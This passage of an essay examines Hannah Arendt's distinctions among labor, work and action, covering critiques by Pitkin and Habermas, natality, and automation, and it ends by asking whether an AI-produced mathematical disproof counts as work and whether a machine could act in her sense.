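Pitkin takes McCarthy's question further by asking what holds Arendt's citizens together. If each wants to distinguish himself and win lasting fame, he needs the others only as an audience. They become means to his private end, which is just what Arendt condemns in *homo faber*. Pitkin compares such citizens to children clamoring to be looked at. Aristotle, from whom Arendt took so much, had a better answer, since his citizens argue about justice, an idea Pitkin calls "conspicuously absent" from Arendt's account.

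Hans Jonas, a philosopher and old friend of Arendt's, raised a related difficulty at Toronto. He said that if politics should make the world a fitting home for human beings, people need some idea of what a fitting home is, which greatness of performance cannot supply. The Frailest Thing's *Hans Jonas and Hannah Arendt on Technology and Ultimate Values* includes this passage of the transcript.

Pitkin argues that justice turns need into politics. Someone who enters a public argument wanting something for himself has to restate "I want" as "I am entitled to", and others can then test the claim by standards that also apply to him. A person who has suffered in silence may discover that thousands of others have the same trouble and that people could change its causes. Pitkin concludes that need endangers public life only when nobody transforms it in this way.

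Pitkin also finds support for this view in Arendt's own books. Arendt writes that most words and deeds are about some "worldly objective reality", the interests that lie between people and connect them. She praises the popular societies of the French Revolution, which demanded food and invented a new way for ordinary people to take part in government. Pitkin therefore suggests that Arendt wanted to keep an attitude out of politics, rather than a subject or a class. People with this attitude see themselves as driven by forces they cannot change.

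Arendt's pages on the labor movement support this reading. She credits European workers with "one of the most glorious" chapters of recent history, and says that when they first entered politics, their organization was the only one in which people acted and spoke as human beings rather than as members of society. She tries to keep action separate from need by distinguishing the trade unions, which pursued economic interests, from the councils, which proposed a new form of government. But the Budapest students included elections and a minimum wage in the same list of demands, and nothing suggests that the wage demand made the demand for elections less political.

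Reading the social as an attitude does not fix the problems in Arendt's account of economic life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that comparing the economy to a household hides the fact that a capitalist economy is a structure of power, with very unequal costs and rewards. A modern economy also differs from a household in that it keeps growing rather than stopping once the day's needs are met.

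The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made power the center of his criticism, though he owed Arendt a good deal. *A Case of Communicative Learning?* (Verovsek 2019) reports that he acknowledged in 2011 that *The Human Condition* had given "essential stimuli" to his first major book, which cites her only three times. Flynn's *Communicative Power* also traces one of his main political concepts to her. In a 1977 essay, Habermas welcomed her idea that power comes from people reaching agreement, but objected that she left out strategic action, such as the competition for office, and that no modern state could free its politics from economic questions. He also described a kind of force that her concept misses. Unequal conditions can keep certain complaints from ever coming up, so that people agree sincerely, and without threats, to arrangements that harm them.

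Habermas charged that Arendt fell back on the old theory of the social contract to explain how power lasts. Jeffrey Champlin replies, in the Hannah Arendt Center's *Habermas on Arendt's Conception of Power* (2013), that Habermas overlooked the difference between a contract and a promise. A promise, in Champlin's view, gives people some stability over time without turning power into a stock that a ruler can draw on. Kenney, in *Habermas y el concepto de poder en la obra de Arendt* (1991), also thinks Habermas's reading rests on basic misunderstandings. Canovan argued in 1983 that Habermas had turned Arendt's idea of acting together into rational agreement, although people can act together while their opinions differ.

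These replies correct Habermas's portrait of Arendt but do not answer his point about hidden force. Arendt had the means to do so. In a footnote she retells Seneca's story that the Roman senate considered making slaves dress alike and then dropped the idea, because the slaves would have recognized one another and become aware of their potential power. On that occasion the senators kept the slaves weak without threatening them, by keeping them from recognizing one another, which is very close to what Habermas describes. But Arendt uses the story to show how dangerous mere appearance was thought to be, and never asks whether wages or housing might isolate people in the same way.

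### What birth adds

Habermas read natality as the temporal side of plurality, meaning that each person can do something unexpected because they were born. Readers have disagreed about whether birth helps explain this capacity. Mentioning birth seems to add little to the claim that people can begin new things, since animals that lack this capacity are born too.

Arendt's answer depends on uniqueness. She quotes Augustine as saying that God created man so "that there be a beginning", and notes that he used different words for the beginning of the world and the beginning that a human being is. The newcomer's uniqueness explains why what he begins is new, but it doesn't prove freedom, since causes might still determine everything a unique creature does. Arendt knew this, and at the end of the volume on willing in *The Life of the Mind* she conceded that the argument was "opaque" and seemed to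 show only that people are doomed to be free by being born.

Birth brings newcomers, which the capacity to begin something new does not do by itself. A society of immortals might have that capacity, but it would never receive newcomers, and after some centuries its members would know one another's ways. In Arendt's account, institutions are frail because every generation brings in people who did not agree to them.

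Arendt has more trouble keeping birth apart from need. She cites the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen for evidence that speech and action are spontaneous, but sets aside his view that they are biologically necessary for an animal as weak and ill-equipped as man. If Gehlen is right, action serves survival, though it might also do more. The Italian philosopher Adriana Cavarero, who embraced the idea of natality, objected that Arendt treats birth as an arrival from nowhere when every child comes from a mother. A newborn can begin very little without years of care, much of which is labor in Arendt's sense.

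## Which of the three activities machines could take over

Arendt never directly asks which of her three activities a machine could perform, but her remarks on kitchens, factories and computers suggest an answer. She expects machines to remove most of the effort of labor. She thinks automation has little work left to take over, because factories had already turned craftsmen into laborers. She is more worried that people will stop engaging in action than that machines will become capable of it.

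### Effort and necessity

Arendt argues that tools reduce the effort of labor but leave the need for it unchanged. A washing machine, for example, spares people the scrubbing, but their clothes still get dirty. She also sees a danger in this relief. In a slave society, everyone saw daily from the slaves' lives what it meant to be subject to need. People with good appliances can forget that they are subject to it, and she thinks nobody can become free without knowing this.

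Arendt also claims that a hundred kitchen gadgets and half a dozen robots in the cellar can never fully replace one servant. She relies on Aristotle, who imagined a shuttle that would weave and a plectrum that would play the lyre with no hand to guide them. As she reports him, such tools would free the craftsman from needing assistants but not the household from needing slaves. A slave serves the process of living, which never finishes the way weaving a piece of cloth does, so only something as alive as the person it serves could take the slave's place.

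Aristotle actually wrote the opposite in the *Politics*, where he says that if tools worked by themselves, craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. Only afterwards does he distinguish tools for producing things from possessions that serve living. Arendt's conclusion rests on that distinction but doesn't follow from it. People need water every day, and pipes replaced the water carrier without being alive. Her doubt about robots has better support from practice. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a study of delivery robots in public spaces, cites research showing that automated systems still depend on people who monitor them and make up for their limitations, although delivery in public spaces differs from household work.

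### Laborers without labor

In her prologue, Arendt takes seriously the prospect of an end to labor, predicting that automation will probably empty the factories within a few decades. Almost seventy years later, millions of people still work in factories, and *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes the newest machines as replacing people in mental tasks, such as translation and document review, rather than in physical ones.

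Arendt points out that freedom from labor is not new. A privileged few had always enjoyed it, and they could turn to politics or philosophy. But she thinks modern society has come to value labor so highly that it no longer knows the activities that once made this freedom worth wanting. She compares the arrival of automation to a fairy-tale wish that comes true when it can only do harm. She calls the result "a society of laborers without labor" and says that nothing could be worse.

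Marx hoped that energy saved from drudgery would go into higher activities. Arendt replies that laborers spend their spare time consuming, and that their appetites grow with the time available. She fears that eventually nothing in the world will be safe from consumption. Such spare time differs from Greek leisure, *skholē*, which meant keeping away from consumption as well as labor and went with a frugal life. She also doesn't think more free time would be historically unusual, since official holidays in the Middle Ages took up 141 days of the year.

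Abundance without effort would also deprive people of the happiness that Arendt finds in labor's rhythm. She writes that the "easy life of the gods" would be lifeless for mortals. Berkowitz (2020), in *Get Back to Laboring*, stresses that Arendt objects to labor only when it crowds out work and action.

Arendt's claim that the *animal laborans* spends spare time only on consumption is too sweeping. European workers fought for shorter hours and used their evenings to run unions and councils, which Arendt admired. She could answer that they were not behaving as the *animal laborans* on those evenings, but that would make her claim true by definition, because the term would cover only people who care for nothing but consumption. Her prediction would then depend on almost everyone now being like this, and she offers little evidence that they are.

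Waelen (2025), in *Rethinking automation and the future of work with Hannah Arendt*, argues that Arendt's three activities of labor, work and action can improve the debate about automation, which now centers on whether there will be enough jobs and whether they will be meaningful. A government that found a new job for every displaced worker would have solved the problem as most economists see it. Arendt would still ask whether anyone in those jobs made something lasting or had any part in public life.

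### From the hand tool to the automatic factory

A carpenter guides his hammer by hand, but a worker on an assembly line has to fit the rhythm of his body to the machine throughout the shift. Arendt thinks this difference explains why people argue about adjusting human beings to machines, when nobody ever wondered whether a carpenter was properly adjusted to his hammer. She writes that even the simplest machine guides the body's labor and eventually replaces it.

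*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) draws a similar contrast between a saw and a chatbot. A person sawing wood puts in labor, often more than the saw's maker did, while a person using a chatbot contributes only the prompt. Like the machines Arendt describes, a chatbot replaces human effort, but it doesn't impose a rhythm on anyone's body, and its user can stop at any time.

Arendt divides the history of modern technology into stages. The steam engine used natural forces much as watermills had, and early machine tools imitated the human hand. With electricity, people went from merely interrupting natural processes, as they do when they fell a tree, to starting processes that would never have happened without them. Manufacturing, once a series of separate steps, became one continuous flow. Automation completed this change, and Arendt thought nuclear technology might be the next stage.

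Arendt took much of her picture of automation from the American engineer and consultant John Diebold, whose book *Automation* appeared in 1952. Diebold warned designers not to copy the operator's hand movements and wanted them to redesign products to suit the machine. Arendt saw this as the reverse of the workshop, where a carpenter chooses his tools to suit the chair. If the machine's capacities decide the shape of the chair, nobody asks any longer whether the chair is beautiful or even especially useful. She therefore asked whether machines still served the world of things or had begun to destroy it, and thought the familiar question of whether people are masters or slaves of their machines missed the point.

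Diebold expected machines to also take over monitoring and control, which would release human brain power as earlier machines had released muscle. In a footnote, Arendt comments that both kinds of machine release labor, "and not work". The division of labor had already split the craftsman's job into motions that took no special skill, so he had disappeared from the factory before automation. She finds it a little comic that Diebold hoped repair jobs would give people the satisfaction of making something new.

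Arendt leaves workmanship one place in industry, the design and construction of models before mass production begins. This looked like a small exception in 1958, but it is larger now because a machine that designs chairs takes over workmanship in her sense, as well as the labor of stamping them out.

In *Arendt among the machines*, Charlton (2025) applies the three activities to two digital platforms and proposes using them to judge how future technologies will affect political freedom. Charlton points out that the technologies Arendt feared were huge and easy to see, whereas algorithms and AI are largely invisible. It is hard to tell from a finished chair, for example, whether a person or a program designed it.

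### Why Arendt ranked computers with labor power

At the end of her chapter on work, Arendt separates three mental activities that people often call thinking. Thought, in her sense, has no aim outside itself and produces no results. Cognition aims to find out something definite and ends when it succeeds. It can fail, as a carpenter fails when he makes a table with two legs. Logical reasoning means drawing conclusions from premises, and a healthy brain has to accept those conclusions, as it has to accept that two and two are four.

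Arendt compares the compulsion of logic to hunger. She regards logical ability as a kind of brain power, which intelligence tests measure much as other devices measure bodily strength, and she ranks it with labor power. She puts computers in the same class. The electronic machines of her day multiplied by adding repeatedly at great speed, and she saw this as the old method of dividing labor by breaking a task into its simplest motions. If human beings were only animals with superior brains, she says, these machines would be artificial little men. She concludes instead that Hobbes was wrong to consider "reckoning with consequences" the highest human capacity, and that this kind of brain power cannot build a world.

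*AI and the Economy* also describes AI as labor ("synthetic labor"), but the agreement is mostly in wording. The paper uses the term because AI performs tasks that people used to do as labor in the economist's sense, which includes translating a novel as well as sorting invoices. Arendt would ask whether a task produced anything durable.

### A disproof written by an AI

A recent result in mathematics tests Arendt's classification. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, rules that map each point of a space to a point in the same space. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex numbers, every linear operator maps at least one line into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind most important to physics, maps some smaller closed subspace other than zero into itself.

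On December 2, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, which proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such part. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an internal version of the model found the proof on November 14. Nine days earlier, it had read a construction that Anthropic's rival OpenAI had used for a more modest problem. OpenAI had kept the building blocks of its operator separate, while Claude linked copies of one block by small disturbances. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the wording. The company also released a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

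If everything a computer does is logical reasoning, then producing the disproof was labor. That description fits the checking in Lean well, since the program must accept any valid step, but it doesn't fit the discovery. The search had a definite question, could have failed, and ended when the answer was found, all of which Arendt considers marks of cognition. She also writes that scientific results join the human artifice "like all other things". By her criteria, then, the disproof is closer to a product of work, such as a table, than to a product of labor, such as bread.

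To tell work from labor, Arendt looks at the whole process and what it leaves behind. She doesn't call a carpenter a laborer because his sawing is repetitive, and running on enormous numbers of additions and multiplications doesn't by itself make what Claude does labor either. Her remark about computers described machines that calculated quickly, and she gave no reason why it should hold for a machine that completes an inquiry. It also doesn't matter that mathematicians had set the question, because a carpenter who builds what a customer orders is still working.

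However, a proof in a computer file is not yet part of a shared world. Arendt thought writing stayed dead until a reader brought it back to life, and this paper soon had readers. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) ran the Lean version through three separate proof checkers, and all three accepted it. Someone also had to compare the theorem in Lean with the one mathematicians had asked about, and Go Check Yourself found that they match. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published an explanation of the construction for human readers.

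In her prologue, Arendt worried that people might become unable to think and speak about what they were able to do, and so would "need artificial machines to do our thinking and speaking". A five-page proof that a mathematician can explain to his colleagues doesn't confirm that fear, though a proof of five million pages might. No proof could settle whether Claude thinks in Arendt's sense, because she describes thought as having no results to show.

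### Speech without a speaker

Arendt mentions robots once in her account of action. If no speech accompanied deeds, she says, "not acting men but performing robots" would carry them out, and nobody would understand what they had done. She is writing about people here and assumes that robots are mute. Chatbots can produce speech, so muteness no longer distinguishes machines from those who act. But she expects speech to do more than convey information in fluent sentences, since a sign language could convey it just as well or better. In action, the speaker identifies himself as the one who did the deed and announces what he means to do next.

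In her last pages, Arendt raises a different worry, that the society of jobholders requires only "a sheer automatic functioning" of its members, as if the only decision left to each person were to give up his individuality. Behaviorism, the psychology that explains people by their trained responses to stimuli, troubles her because it could become true. People would then have given up action themselves rather than lost it to machines, and their remaining behavior would be easy to automate.

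Arendt also describes an incomplete kind of action. Scientists who release nuclear energy act in the sense that they begin something nobody can fully foresee. But they act on nature rather than among people, so their deeds do not reveal who they are or produce stories. Without stretching her text, one could argue that an AI system that set off events its makers had not planned would act in this reduced sense.

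Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, give AI a larger role. They discuss people who ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT to describe them, then dispute, edit and share the description. Longo and Kudina think this exchange can prompt self-knowledge, whereas several other writers fear that algorithms are replacing it. They cite earlier work that presents AI as a "co-producer of sense". They also use Arendt against the demand to open AI's "black box", meaning its hidden inner workings. They argue that people who expect to find an algorithm's politics in its code repeat Plato's mistake of distrusting what appears in public.

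They make a good case that people can judge an algorithm's effects without reading its code. But an algorithm can help produce meaning without acting. A chatbot that describes someone as patient and ambitious names only "what" she is, in Arendt's terms. She shows "who" she is when she tells her friends the description is wrong.

### What a machine would have to be

Arendt calls action the prerogative of man, which excludes machines in advance. *Making sense of the human in human-centered AI* (2025) recommends her view of human life as political to the designers of "human-centered AI", and counts exceptionalism, the belief that humans are special, among the assumptions it finds in their field. But Arendt is herself an exceptionalist about action. To test whether a machine could act, it would be fairer to drop the word "human" from her criteria and see what remains.

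One criterion is uniqueness. Arendt says that every object is other than every other object, that living things also vary, and that only human beings can express their difference from one another. Two fresh copies of an AI model differ only in being separate objects. After a year of different conversations, they might differ a good deal, and people might come to recognize each of them. But readers also feel that they know Hamlet, a fictional character, so the impression of knowing someone is weak evidence that the person exists.

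Being manufactured cannot be enough to disqualify a newcomer, although birth looks like a firmer barrier because engineers make an AI model for a purpose, as a carpenter makes a chair. In the sentence from Augustine on which Arendt relies, God creates the first beginner, who was therefore not born. In her prologue she discusses people whom scientists might one day produce artificially, and although the idea alarms her, she calls the result "future man". The newcomer must begin something of its own, and Claude's operator, though new, answered a question that others had been asking for decades.

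The criterion of answerability begs the question least, since it depends on how others can deal with the one who acted. Arendt's remedies for the risks of action are forgiveness and promises, and both need someone who can be held to what he did or said. For example, in January 2013 the mathematicians Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that settled the invariant subspace problem in the affirmative. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras, a gap came to light within days. They could not close it, so they withdrew the paper and promised to announce nothing further until other specialists had reviewed it. Claude could easily write such a promise, but if the flawed proof had been Claude's, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the paper, and it is hard to say what holding Claude to its word would have involved.
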